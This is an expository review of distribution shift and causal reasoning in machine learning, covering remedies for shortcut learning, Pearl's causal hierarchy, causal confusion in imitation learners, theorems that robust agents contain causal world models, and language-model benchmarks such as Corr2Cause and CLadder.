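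Test-time adaptation makes such adjustments while the model is in use. For example, a network may recompute the averages it uses to standardise its features when images start coming from a new scanner. Wang and colleagues judge this effective for mild shifts. But adaptation can't supply a fact that is in neither the training data nor the new inputs, such as a medical guideline issued last week. For those cases they recommend systems that look things up, use tools or pass the question to a person. They support this recommendation with argument rather than measurements, and they call their formal claim, that outside resources extend what a system can handle, tautological.

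Methods that train a model on its own predictions can also fail when the model relies on a shortcut. If the shortcut is wrong 90% of the time after the shift, most of the labels the model gives itself will be wrong, and training on them reinforces the error.

### Declining to answer

A model can also abstain, passing a case to a person when its confidence falls below a threshold or when the input lies too far from its training data. This works only if confidence is low, or the distance large, when the model's answer is wrong.

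The example with two clues shows how this can fail. The trained predictor's confidence is 98.7% when the clues agree and 83% when they disagree. Suppose it answers only when they agree. In the old domain, it answers 77% of cases and gets 98.7% of those right. In the new domain, where the shortcut is right only 10% of the time, it answers 26% of cases and gets 31% of those right, with the same 98.7% confidence. Looking for unfamiliar inputs wouldn't help either, because every combination of the two clues occurred in training.

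The predictor's abstention rate is more useful here than its individual decisions. The share of cases it declines rises from 23% to 74%, and a hospital could notice that within a few dozen patients, without labeling any of them.

Abstention is harder for language models because their training data are usually secret and because, as Wang and colleagues note, the models often give fluent wrong answers without any sign of error.

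### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Knowledge it needs | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant risk minimisation | Training domains in which the shortcut varies in strength | No consistent gain on DomainBed or eight tabular tasks; gains of 6.9 to 58.1 points on inverted text shortcuts |
| Averaging networks or their weights | None beyond the training data | Large gains over ordinary training in image tests |
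| Group DRO | A group label for every training example | Worst group on tissue slides up from 9.2% to 53.9%; worse on one set of faces |
| Retraining the last layer | A small balanced set with group labels | Weak with 8 images per group, good with 93 |
| Adding altered images | An expert to check them | Best in six of nine settings, no gain in one |
| Causal features only | Every direct cause, and a mechanism that stays the same | No better than using all features in any of 16 tasks, and usually worse |
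| More varied data | Which variations will matter | Worked for drawings, failed for unseen kinds of doodle |
| Training with unlabelled new inputs | What the two domains share | 48.4% to 87.3% on Waterbirds with one method; older methods sometimes did harm |
| Test-time adaptation | That the shift is mild, or of a known type | Exact for label shift if the new frequencies are known; cannot supply missing facts |
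| A few labelled new examples | Candidate models that differ clearly | Proven to help for linear models under large shifts |
| Abstention | A score that worsens when answers are wrong | Can fail case by case while its rate still reveals the shift |

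## Why can observation alone not settle what causes what?

Several remedies for distribution shift depend on knowing what causes what. Observations alone cannot establish this, however many there are, because different causal relationships can produce exactly the same data.

Pearl's three levels (association, intervention and counterfactual) distinguish the questions we can answer using such a table from those we can't. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates all three with an invented drug. The paper specifies every mechanism, so the right answers are known. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to some disease. The drug helps resistant patients and kills the others. Nearly all resistant patients have high blood pressure and nobody else does. Doctors give the drug to 90% of patients with high blood pressure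 and to 10% of the rest.

- Association: how many of the patients who took the drug survived? The answer is 74%, against 32% of those who didn't take it.
- Intervention: how many would survive if everybody had to take it? Only 25% would, against 40% if nobody took it.
- Counterfactual: of the patients who went untreated and died, how many would the drug have saved? About 2%.

Recommending the drug to everybody on the basis of the first answer would be a disaster. Treated patients do well because the doctors mostly pick people whom the drug helps. The third answer shows that the doctors missed very few of those people. No experiment could measure this third answer directly, since nobody can go back and treat a patient who has died.

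### One table, two explanations

A café has a heater on its terrace. Let X be 1 on evenings when the heater is on and 0 otherwise, and let Y be 1 on evenings when customers sit outside and 0 otherwise. Each variable is 1 on half of all evenings, and the two are equal on 90% of evenings.

| | Customers outside | Nobody outside |
|---|---|---|
| Heater on | 45% | 5% |
| Heater off | 5% | 45% |

Perhaps the heater attracts customers. In that case the waiter switches it on at random, and Y copies X with a 10% chance of error. If somebody now makes sure that the heater is on, customers will sit outside with probability 0.9:

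$$P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1)) = 0.9$$

Or perhaps customers come as they please, and the waiter usually switches the heater on when he sees them. Then X copies Y with a 10% chance of error. Switching the heater on from outside brings nobody, so customers sit there as often as they always did:

$$P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1)) = 0.5$$

Both explanations produce exactly the table above. A network trained to predict customers from the heater will be right 90% of the time under either, and any training objective calculated from these data has the same value under both. Collecting data on more evenings or training a larger network would therefore not show which explanation is correct.

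A record of times might show that the heater always comes on first. That would rule out the second explanation, but not a third, in which the waiter switches the heater on early because a band is playing, and the band brings the customers.

The table narrows the answer somewhat. On 45% of evenings the heater was on and customers came, and on 5% it was on and nobody came. Forcing it on would have changed nothing on those evenings. The probability of customers with the heater forced on must therefore lie between 0.45 and 0.95, but the data don't determine where in that range it falls.

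### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove in their causal hierarchy theorem that, for almost every causal model, even complete data from one level leave some questions at a higher level open. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over causal models has zero probability of being an exception. The proof covers models with finitely many variables, finitely many values for each, and no causal loops.

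Observations (level one) never settle every question about interventions (level two), whatever the true model is. If variables in the true model are correlated, one can write a rival model that produces the same data, but in which a single hidden variable sets all the observed ones and none of these affects another. If no variable in the true model affects any other, one can add an effect that never shows in the data, such as a drug that would save one type of patient who never happens to take it.

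Similarly, experiments can't generally answer the counterfactual questions at level three. Suppose that half the patients survive in each arm of a large drug trial. The drug may do nothing, or it may save everyone who would otherwise have died and kill everyone who would otherwise have lived. The trial results would be the same either way, but a patient who took the drug and died would have died without it in the first case and lived without it in the second. Experiments can settle some counterfactuals. For example, if a light always comes on when its switch is up and never when it is down, experiments with the switch also show what would have happened had it been in the other position.

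The theorem shows that causal inference requires something besides data from the lower level, but Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a proof that causal inference is impossible. According to *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021), researchers usually add assumptions that rule out some of the possible causal models, then work with those that remain.

### What closes the gap

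A randomised experiment replaces whatever normally sets X with something unrelated to everything else. The café could toss a coin each afternoon to decide whether to turn on the heater that evening. If customers then sit outside on 90% of the evenings with heating and 10% of those without, the heater attracts them. If they sit outside on 50% of evenings either way, it doesn't.

Data from several domains can sometimes replace the experiment. Suppose a second café differs only in that its waiter likes the heater and has it on four evenings out of five. If heaters attract customers, people will sit outside there on 74% of evenings (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). If they don't, the figure will still be 50%. The comparison proves little if the cafés also differ in other ways, for example if the second is in a livelier street.

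The third option is to measure the confounder and adjust for it. If Z is a set of variables that X does not affect, and it accounts for every common cause of X and Y, then

$$P(Y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid x, z)\,P(z)$$

In words, we find the effect of X within each group z, then average these effects, weighting each group by its share of the whole population. In the example of the invented drug, Z is blood pressure.

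| Blood pressure | Share of all patients | Survive with the drug | Survive without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 23.75% | 100% | 70% |
| Normal | 76.25% | 1.6% | 30.7% |

With the drug, the sum is 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.016 = 0.25. Without it, the sum is 0.2375 × 0.70 + 0.7625 × 0.307 = 0.40. These are the correct answers at level two, calculated entirely from observations. The raw comparison was wrong because it weighted the groups differently for each treatment. About 74% of treated patients have high blood pressure, but only 3% of untreated patients do.

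This works because we know, though not from the table, that doctors decide by blood pressure and by nothing else that bears on survival. If they also considered how ill the patient looked and nobody recorded it, the same sum would give a wrong answer, and nothing in the table would reveal the error. Even a correct causal graph may not be enough when a confounder is hidden. Bareinboim and colleagues construct two models with the same graph and observational data, but P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 5/8 in one and 1/4 in the other.

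### Imitators that copy an effect

A program that only predicts can often ignore whether a correlation is causal, because the correlation is useful for as long as it holds. An agent has to account for causation because its actions are interventions. *Do-JEPA* (2026) describes this mismatch in world models, which learn from logs to predict what happened next, whereas planning requires predicting what would happen if the agent took one action instead of another.

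The mismatch is easiest to see in imitation learning, which trains a policy to reproduce an expert's actions from recordings. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from video that includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Because braking lasts a while, the light reliably predicts that the driver is braking now, and it is much easier to detect than a pedestrian. The network learns to brake when the light is on, which is nearly always right in the recordings. On the road, however, the network has to start braking itself, and the light stays off until it does. The same network drives well with the dashboard covered.

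To test this, they added the expert's previous action to the inputs for two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. In the games, they showed it as a small symbol in the picture. All the policies had almost no error on held-out recordings. But when the policies had to act, those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the policy with the extra symbol predicted the expert's moves better than the ordinary policy but played worse.

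The same pattern appeared in an earlier study of driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's recent path had a lower error on held-out recordings than one that didn't, but it drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. The collision counts varied a lot, so their exact ratio means little. Testing on held-out recordings can't reveal the fault because the expert is driving in them.

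Their remedy uses interventions. They train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, let it act with different subsets, and keep the subset that earns the most reward. On the two control tasks, this method found the true causes after tens of trial runs. In Pong and one other game, it matched a policy that had never seen the symbol. These were all artificial set-ups, and the method needs inputs that are already separated into meaningful variables. It did worse when the researchers mixed up the variables of one control task.

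Not everyone accepts the causal diagnosis. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (November 2026) reports that one earlier work attributed the problem to covariate shift instead, meaning that the imitator's own mistakes take it to situations the expert never met. The two accounts seem compatible, since the shift is what makes a wrong choice of cause matter. The same paper lists cases from current robotics, including general-purpose robot policies that tie their actions to the camera angle and ignore the instruction. Each case has so far needed its own fix. The general remedy is to let the imitator act and keep asking the expert what to do in the situations it reaches, which takes a lot of the expert's time.

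### Agents that take their own guesses as evidence

A second failure can occur even when a model has learnt the expert's behaviour perfectly. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert correctly learns that the opened box always contains the prize.

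Now the model has to choose a box without being told where the prize is. It picks box 1 at random. In the recordings, the prize was there whenever the expert opened box 1, so the model predicts a prize with certainty, although the correct probability is one half. The hidden location is a confounder because it determined both the expert's choice and what the expert found. Ortega and colleagues call the model's error self-delusion.

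The two ways of updating differ by one factor. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the observation that follows:

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The first line is correct when an expert chose the action, because the expert's choice is evidence about θ. The second is correct when the model chose the action itself, because its own choice is not evidence about θ, so it can learn only from what happens afterwards.

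They also simulated a game with five levers, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The recorded expert pulls the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the model pulls lever 3 and wins nothing. The loss divides the odds that lever 3 is the best, compared with any other lever, by three. But if the model treats its own pull as an expert's, the pull multiplies those odds by six, so they double even though the model lost. In two of three runs where the model did this, it settled on a wrong lever. In one of those two, it pulled lever 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. When the model treated its pulls as interventions, it tried more levers and came to favour the best one in all three runs.

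Language models face the same risk, since they are trained on text by people who knew things that aren't on the page, and then continue from their own output. A chatbot that guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu may then treat the guess as evidence, as if it had been written by someone who had read the menu. The error is negligible when the rest of the conversation makes the facts clear, and it disappears if there is no hidden confounder.

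Training can remove it if the expert is available. The learner acts, the expert shows what he would have done in that situation, and training moves the learner towards that action. Ortega and colleagues regarded the problem as open when only recordings are available. If the learner opens box 1 and the recorded expert opened box 2, the recording does not show what happens next, and the prize may have been elsewhere in a different recording. Adding recordings doesn't solve this. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, reached a similar conclusion for tasks in which the hidden fact gradually becomes clear. They proved that imitators trained on the consequences of their own actions learn to recover from early mistakes, whereas those trained only on recordings may keep repeating their earlier actions.

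### Learning from other people's experiments

The main reply to Pearl, which he has conceded for text, is that passively received data need not be observational. A medical student who reads about a drug trial learns the results of an intervention without performing one. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) makes the same point about textbooks, where a sentence about what happens when one holds a variable fixed is already a level-two claim.

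Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, tested how much a network can learn about causal strategies from passive training. They generated recordings of an expert program working with five variables, A to E, whose causal graph changed in every episode. The program first set each variable in turn and observed the effects. It was then told to make one variable as large as possible, and used the effects it had observed to decide how. The network learnt by imitating these recordings and never acted during training.

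In every training episode, D had no direct or indirect effect on E, though the two could correlate. In the tests, the network acted for itself in systems where the strongest influence on E ran through D, and it still earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's more closely than they matched any of four simpler rules, two based only on correlations and two based on the best single result of the experiments. It had therefore learnt how to find out which variables affect which, rather than just memorising the answers, and could use a result that no recording contained. A further test confirmed that it had to intervene in the new system, not just watch it.

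In a version with ten variables, a cue marked five as relevant, and the expert experimented only on those. The network learnt to do the same for combinations of variables it had never seen marked together.

This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the recordings contained interventions and the network could make its own. It is also consistent with the prize and the frog, where the expert knew something that the recordings left out. The expert with five variables started out ignorant, and the recordings included everything it learned. An imitator can copy such an expert's method without guessing at hidden reasons.

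Explanations helped when the right rule was harder to infer. In another task, one object in a scene was unique in colour, shape and texture, and picking it up earned a reward, so the recordings did not show which feature mattered. Networks that also learnt to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose by shape when the three unique features no longer belonged to the same object, and the same held for colour and texture. Lampinen and colleagues then gave a related puzzle, in words, to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and no training beyond next-word prediction. Only two of the three features ever mattered in the prompt's four worked examples. Chinchilla could solve a new case in which the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations and reasoning.

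The researchers acknowledge limits to their result. Their causal graphs were small and had no loops, the possible experiments were few, and the networks had the right number of inputs and outputs built in. The networks also had an unlimited supply of recordings of a nearly perfect expert. The researchers expect agents that learn from their own actions to do better in general, and they still consider confounding a serious difficulty for passive learners, as it is for human scientists.

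## Must an adaptable agent have a causal model?

Lampinen and colleagues trained networks that could work out what causes what, but it is less clear that an agent has to do so to cope with new domains. Many deep learning systems handle a wide range of tasks although nobody designed them to use a causal model. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that if an agent performs well under a large enough set of distribution shifts, one can reconstruct a causal model of its environment from its choices. The proof's premises are demanding, and they determine how much the result implies about actual systems.

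### The premises

The environment is a set of variables linked by a causal graph. The set includes every common cause, though the agent may observe only some of the variables. The agent makes one decision and receives a payoff that depends on the decision and on some of the variables. It also receives a description of the shift that has occurred. Three premises do most of the work:

- The agent's decision does not alter anything in the environment that affects the payoff. Naming a disease, for example, does not change whether the patient has it. This covers prediction and classification but leaves out most robots and games.
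- The best decision depends on how the environment's variables are distributed. If one decision were best in every domain, an agent could always make it and would need no knowledge of the environment.
- The agent has low regret under every mixture of local interventions. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that takes no account of the other variables, such as setting it to 3, adding 2 to it, or swapping yes and no. A mixture chooses between several of these at random, with known probabilities.

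Restricting the shifts to local interventions keeps the argument from being circular. An intervention can make Y depend on X only if Y does not already cause X, so a list of shifts that included this intervention would reveal part of the causal graph.

The agent's decisions under all these shifts, together with the list of variables and the payoff function, are enough to work out the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences the payoff. The reconstruction is exact if the decisions are optimal. Like the causal hierarchy theorem, the result holds for almost all environments. It fails, for example, when a variable changes how much the payoff varies but not its average, because such a variable never affects which decision is best.

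### Reading a probability off a bet

Suppose an agent bets each evening on whether a greenhouse will be cold or warm the next morning, and wins one point for each correct bet. We want to know how the roof vent affects the temperature, but we can see only the bets. In fact, the greenhouse is cold on 70% of mornings if somebody opens the vent and on 10% if somebody shuts it. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) works through an example with these probabilities.

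If we tell the agent that the vent will be open, it bets on cold. If we tell it that somebody will heat the greenhouse until it is warm, it bets on warm. We then mix the two interventions, so that somebody opens the vent with probability q and otherwise heats the greenhouse. The chance of a cold morning is now 0.7q, so the best bet changes from warm to cold when q rises above 5/7, where that chance is one half.

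We don't know the 0.7, but we can find the switching point by asking the agent for its bet at many values of q. If p is the unknown chance of cold with the vent open, then p × 5/7 = 1/2, so p = 0.7. For other payoffs, the switching point satisfies

$$q\,\Delta_1 + (1-q)\,\Delta_2 = 0$$

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the average advantage of one decision over the other under the two interventions. The second intervention fixes everything the payoff depends on, so we can calculate Δ₂ from the payoff function. The equation then gives Δ₁, which contains the unknown probability.

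Next we do the same with the vent shut. The agent already bets on warm, so we mix in an intervention that makes the greenhouse cold. The switch comes at q = 5/9, which gives a 10% chance of cold. This differs from the chance with the vent open, so the vent affects the temperature. We could not have established this from a log showing that open vents and cold mornings go together. In a longer causal chain, we work backwards from the payoff, using the probabilities already found to calculate the next ones.

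An agent with some regret may switch at the wrong point. If its average winnings can be up to 0.1 points below the best possible, it can switch anywhere from q = 0.64 to q = 0.79, and our estimate of the 0.7 can fall anywhere from 0.64 to 0.78. Halving the regret to 0.05 narrows the estimate to between 0.67 and 0.74. Richens and Everitt prove that, in general, the error grows linearly with regret as long as the regret is small. With regret, their method can miss weak causal links, but it does not add links that aren't there.

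Richens and Everitt tested how much regret the method tolerates by simulating 1,000 random environments, each with a decision between two options and two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which caused the other. When the agents' regret could be as large as 30% of the difference in average payoff between the two options, the method still found the right direction of causation in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents were calculated policies with random errors added, not trained networks, so the simulation does not test whether training produces such agents.

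The converse also holds. An agent with the right causal model can calculate the best decision under any of these shifts, and for any other payoff that depends on the same variables. Small errors in the model's probabilities increase regret linearly. Somebody who knows the 70% and the 10% can bet well on the greenhouse under any mixture, including one they have never seen. An approximate causal model is therefore necessary and sufficient for low regret under all the shifts in the premise.

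This limits what any training method can achieve with passive data. Suppose a learner has only examples of an input and a label, and makes no other assumptions. If it could guarantee low regret under all these shifts, we could use its decisions to tell which variable causes the other. The examples do not contain that information, so the learner cannot guarantee this. Unlabelled inputs from shifted domains can in principle supply the missing information, because if an intervention on the label changes the distribution of the inputs, the label must be a cause of the inputs.

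### Agents that change their environment

The premise that decisions do not alter the environment seems the easiest to give up. Richens and Everitt expected their proofs to extend beyond it. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a version of their result for agents whose actions affect their environment, such as a robot that moves around a factory and uses its tools. The paper also applies this version to sequences of decisions in environments that the agent only partly observes. The method in Ceriscioli and Mohan's earlier, shorter paper assumes prior knowledge of which variables the decision directly affects, and it does not recover the probabilities for those variables.

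*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers many goals in one environment instead of one goal in many domains. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. The transition probabilities (the chances that an action in one state leads to another) never change. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as fetching a key and then opening a door, or a choice between such sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.

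Suppose that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its policy then determines an estimate of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition probability of 0.5 and a failure rate δ of 10%, the error is at most 0.106 at depth 51 and 0.053 at depth 201.

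The proof again works by finding a switching point. Suppose a lever sometimes opens a hatch, and an agent has to pull it 100 times. With its first action, the agent commits to one of two goals: that the hatch opens at most k times, or that it opens more than k times. If an optimal agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches 70, the hatch opens on about 70% of pulls.

Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, by contrast, need no world model. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy for such goals gives no useful bounds on the environment's transition probabilities.

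Agents were also tested in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. The recovered transition probabilities were still accurate on average, and the average error shrank at about the rate in the formula as the agents became able to achieve deeper goals.

A world model of this type contains less causal information than an agent needs for new domains. Suppose pulling a lever switches on two lamps at the same moment. The transition probabilities give the chance of each combination of lamps being lit, but they do not show whether current reaches the second lamp through the first. An agent can reach any goal involving the lamps without knowing this, but if somebody unscrews the first lamp, the agent needs to know whether the second will still light.

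### Random policies, hidden states and uneven competence

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent sees the full state and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. With random policies, the failure rate must be below one half, because an agent can reach one half by tossing a fair coin between two goals, and nothing can be learned from those choices. The error still shrinks like 1/√n, but the bound is looser.

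Cifuentes also proved that much simpler goals are enough for deterministic policies. Each goal offers a choice between only two sequences, such as the hatch opening r times in a row or staying shut s times in a row. The error also shrinks faster, like (log n)/n.

Cifuentes points out that the extension to hidden states is weaker than it sounds. Even if every state looks the same to the agent, the theorem implies that its policy encodes the true transition probabilities, because the goals refer to the true states and the agent can reach a goal without any sign that it has done so. Since there is no penalty for taking a long time, the agent can also pursue these goals optimally by choosing its first action well and moving at random after that. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world at all.

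A larger difficulty is that few agents are about equally good at everything. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that an imperfect policy that depends only on the current state and the goal will exceed any fixed failure rate below 100% on some sufficiently deep goal. Small faults compound, so an agent that is 1% less likely than the best agent to get past some step is 63% less likely to get past it 100 times in a row. Considering ever deeper goals therefore can't make the bound of Richens and colleagues arbitrarily tight unless the agent is perfect.

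Lu and colleagues instead test an agent on goals whose best chance of success depends on a single transition. If the agent's failure rate on these goals is below one half, its behaviour determines that transition probability with an error of at most

$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P)$$

The estimate is good when δ is small, even if the agent performs very badly elsewhere in the environment. This guarantee does not cover the parts where the agent performs badly. For those parts, one can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour would count as competent, so the behaviour alone does not show what the agent has learnt.

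In a maze with 625 cells, an agent found nearly the shortest route to a key and a door placed at transitions that had passed the test. It often went round in circles when it had to reach a pen and paper placed at transitions that had failed. The agent planned its routes with an explicit model estimated from experience, so the experiment shows that the test can locate the reliable parts of a model. It doesn't show that a network trained without an explicit model would develop one. The test needs the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it, for comparison, so it is useful for auditing an agent in a simulator but not for exploring an unknown world.

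### What it means to contain a model

In all these theorems, an agent "contains" a model if someone else could recover the model from the agent's behaviour. An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, objects that "world model" suggests a part of the agent that it consults when deciding, and the proof does not establish that such a part exists. The post compares this with a theorem about betting. If a person's bets are consistent enough, one can calculate a number for how much the person values each outcome, but that doesn't mean the person has such numbers in mind. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not show that an agent uses the model to plan.

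Learning what happens inside a network requires examining its internal activity. Richens and Everitt cite a study of a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board in the network's internal activity, and when they altered it, the predicted moves changed to match, even for positions outside the training distribution. This shows that the network used a representation of the board, but that is less than a full model of how actions change the world.

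The theorems apply to any agent that meets the premises, regardless of its design or training. They therefore support Pearl's view that a robust agent needs causal knowledge, but not the claim that deep learning cannot acquire it. Richens and colleagues see their result as a reason to build agents with explicit world models, since any agent that meets the premises has to learn a world model anyway. This is an argument about convenience, because an agent trained without an explicit model could also meet the premises. The theorems also do not show that ordinary training will produce a causal model. Richens and Everitt argue that training on many domains rewards learning one, but note that this cannot work if the training data are too limited to identify the model.

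*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compares models with and without a built-in causal graph. Their out-of-distribution error was about the same when both were trained on matched data and could observe everything. The graph helped when observations were incomplete or the layout of the environment changed.

### How far real shifts meet the premises

Richens and Everitt's premise covers a very large set of shifts. Ten yes-or-no variables allow about a million local interventions (4¹⁰), since one can leave each variable alone, force it to yes, force it to no or swap its values, and the premise also includes mixtures of these interventions. A move to a new hospital changes only some of the variables, and an agent that only has to cope with that move may need to know little about causes. This is one reason the theorem is compatible with the finding that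 causal features did not help on tabular tasks.

Current systems can fail to meet the theorem's premise of low regret even on a single shift. The standard tissue-slide network did far worse at the new hospital than the best networks, so its regret was large. The theorem therefore implies nothing about whether the network had learnt a causal model, and it might have learnt one and used it badly.

Some real shifts also fall outside the premise, which covers only local interventions such as moving an object in a picture, adding noise or hiding some of the agent's inputs. If a new variable appears or people change how they select the data, the theorems do not guarantee that a causal model would be enough to cope. A change of payoff is outside the premise too, but a causal model is enough for that if the new payoff depends on the same variables.

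In practice, an agent rarely receives a description of the shift. Richens and Everitt reply that the description only makes the task easier, so an agent that does well without it must also have a causal model. This is correct, but few agents could do well without the description, because regret compares the agent with the best policy for the shift that actually occurred. An agent that can't tell whether somebody has heated or cooled the greenhouse will sometimes bet wrongly, however much it knows about greenhouses.

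Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, study agents that have to infer the domain from their own experience. Suppose a delivery robot must turn left at a junction in one building and right at an identical junction in another. They prove that if the robot performs close to optimally in both buildings, its memory at the junction must differ between them. But the robot could meet this requirement by remembering only "left" or "right", which is far from a causal model. Recovering from its memory how the building responds to its actions requires that the memory also contain enough information to predict how well each action would serve a range of other goals, chosen to test what happens one step ahead.

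Richens and Everitt's example of an adaptable agent is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had some treatment. To make good decisions without first experimenting, the doctor must already know how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms. A doctor who can order tests and watch how the first patients respond can start with less knowledge, because the premise of low regret applies only to agents that cannot learn in the new domain.

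## How well do language models answer causal questions?

A language model can use different abilities to answer a causal question correctly. It may recall a causal fact from its training text, such as that smoking causes cancer, work out the consequences of causal rules stated in the question, or infer from data which variable causes which. A model can be good at one of these and poor at another, but many test scores combine them.

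### Causal parrots

In 2023 Kıcıman and colleagues reported that language models given only the names of variables identified causes better than older methods, which relied on measurements. According to *Causals* (2026), the language models drew on knowledge from their training. For example, a model can answer a causal question about altitude and temperature without measurements of either.

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, argued that such successes are recitation. A person can work out that altitude affects temperature from measurements at many altitudes and suitable assumptions, or read it in an encyclopedia. A model trained on the encyclopedia learns which causal statements go with which questions, and can answer correctly without having inferred a cause. Text also contains false causal claims, which would explain why models are right on some questions and wrong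 on others. The researchers regard learning causal facts from text as a loophole in the causal hierarchy theorem, because text can supply the causal assumptions that observations lack.

"Causal Parrots" concludes that language models "cannot be causal", which goes further than its argument supports. By the paper's own definition, a model is causal with respect to a question if it has the right fact about the intervention, even if it learned that fact from text. The paper adds that reading a fact doesn't give the understanding that comes from measuring it, but by this standard most people don't understand that smoking causes cancer, because they learned it from others. The thesis is more useful as a prediction that models should do badly on causal questions whose answers are not in their training text.

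### Inferring causes from correlations

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, tested this with Corr2Cause, a set of more than 200,000 questions about variables named only by letters. Each question lists which variables correlate and which are independent, and the model has to decide whether a proposed causal relation must follow. A short one might be:

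> A, B and C are the only variables. A correlates with C, and B correlates with C, but A and B are independent. Does A directly cause C?

The answer is yes. A and B would correlate if C caused both, if A caused C and C caused B, or if B caused C and C caused A. The only possibility left is that A and B both cause C. If the question instead said that A and B correlate but become independent once C is known, three causal graphs would fit. C would cause A in two of them, so the answer would be no.

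Two assumptions make these questions answerable: there are no hidden variables, and no independence is a coincidence.

Only about 19% of the answers in Corr2Cause are yes, so a model that always answers no is right about 81% of the time. Results are therefore usually given as F1 scores, which are high only if a model finds most of the true yeses and gives few false ones. A model that always answers no scores zero. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) lists early results in which random guessing scored 20.4 and GPT-4 scored 29.1. Further training on Corr2Cause raised the score of one small model, RoBERTa, to 94.7, but it fell to 55.5 when the questions were reworded. The score of a version of GPT-3 fell from 85.5 to 47.0 when the variables were renamed. These models had learnt the wording of the training questions, so their apparent causal reasoning failed under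 distribution shift.

Models trained to reason at length did better. In July 2025 Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar reported scores of 66.3 for OpenAI's o3-mini and 64.6 for DeepSeek-R1. These scores are not quite comparable with GPT-4's, because the prompt also explained a standard algorithm for finding causal graphs. When the researchers split the algorithm into four prompts, each using the result of the previous one, the scores rose to 83.8 and 79.8. The models could apparently carry out most of the steps but made more mistakes when they had to do them all at once.

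Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, claim that language models' failure at causal discovery is fundamental. Their theorem is that training cannot teach a model to separate causal graphs whose descriptions are almost identical. But it applies only to training that leaves a network's internal features nearly unchanged, and they do not show that modern training does this. In their own method, a language model predicts what would happen under various interventions, and an outside program keeps track of the candidate graphs. On the Corr2Cause benchmark, the method matched models trained on the benchmark, such as a version of LLaMA-7B that scored 92.0, although its own language model was not trained on it.

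That is a good result, but the interventions are hypothetical. The model works them out from the same list of correlations, so the method can organise the reasoning but adds no evidence. Roy and Parbhoo also report an advantage on a larger test with up to 24 variables, but the correct answer to every question in that test is no, so a program that always answered no would get full marks.

### Applying causal rules

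CLadder, also from 2023, provides the causal graph and the relevant probabilities, so the model only has to choose the right calculation and carry it out. *Causals* reports that it has 10,112 questions, covering association, intervention and counterfactuals. A question of this type might describe a garden where half of the beds are sunny, and the gardener fertilises 80% of those and 20% of the shady ones.

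| Bed | Tomatoes ripen with fertiliser | Tomatoes ripen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 80% | 90% |
| Shady | 30% | 40% |

One example of a causal question is whether fertiliser makes tomatoes more likely to ripen. In this example, fertiliser lowers the chance of ripening by ten percentage points in both sunny beds and shady ones, so the answer is no. Tomatoes still ripen in 70% of fertilised beds and only 50% of the others, because most fertilised beds are sunny.

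Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* that Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, now scores 71.2% on CLadder, and a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family scores 82.3%. Guessing would score about 50%. Trying to score much higher may not be worthwhile, because eight of the 50 CLadder questions the researchers checked by hand were missing information, ambiguous or wrongly marked.

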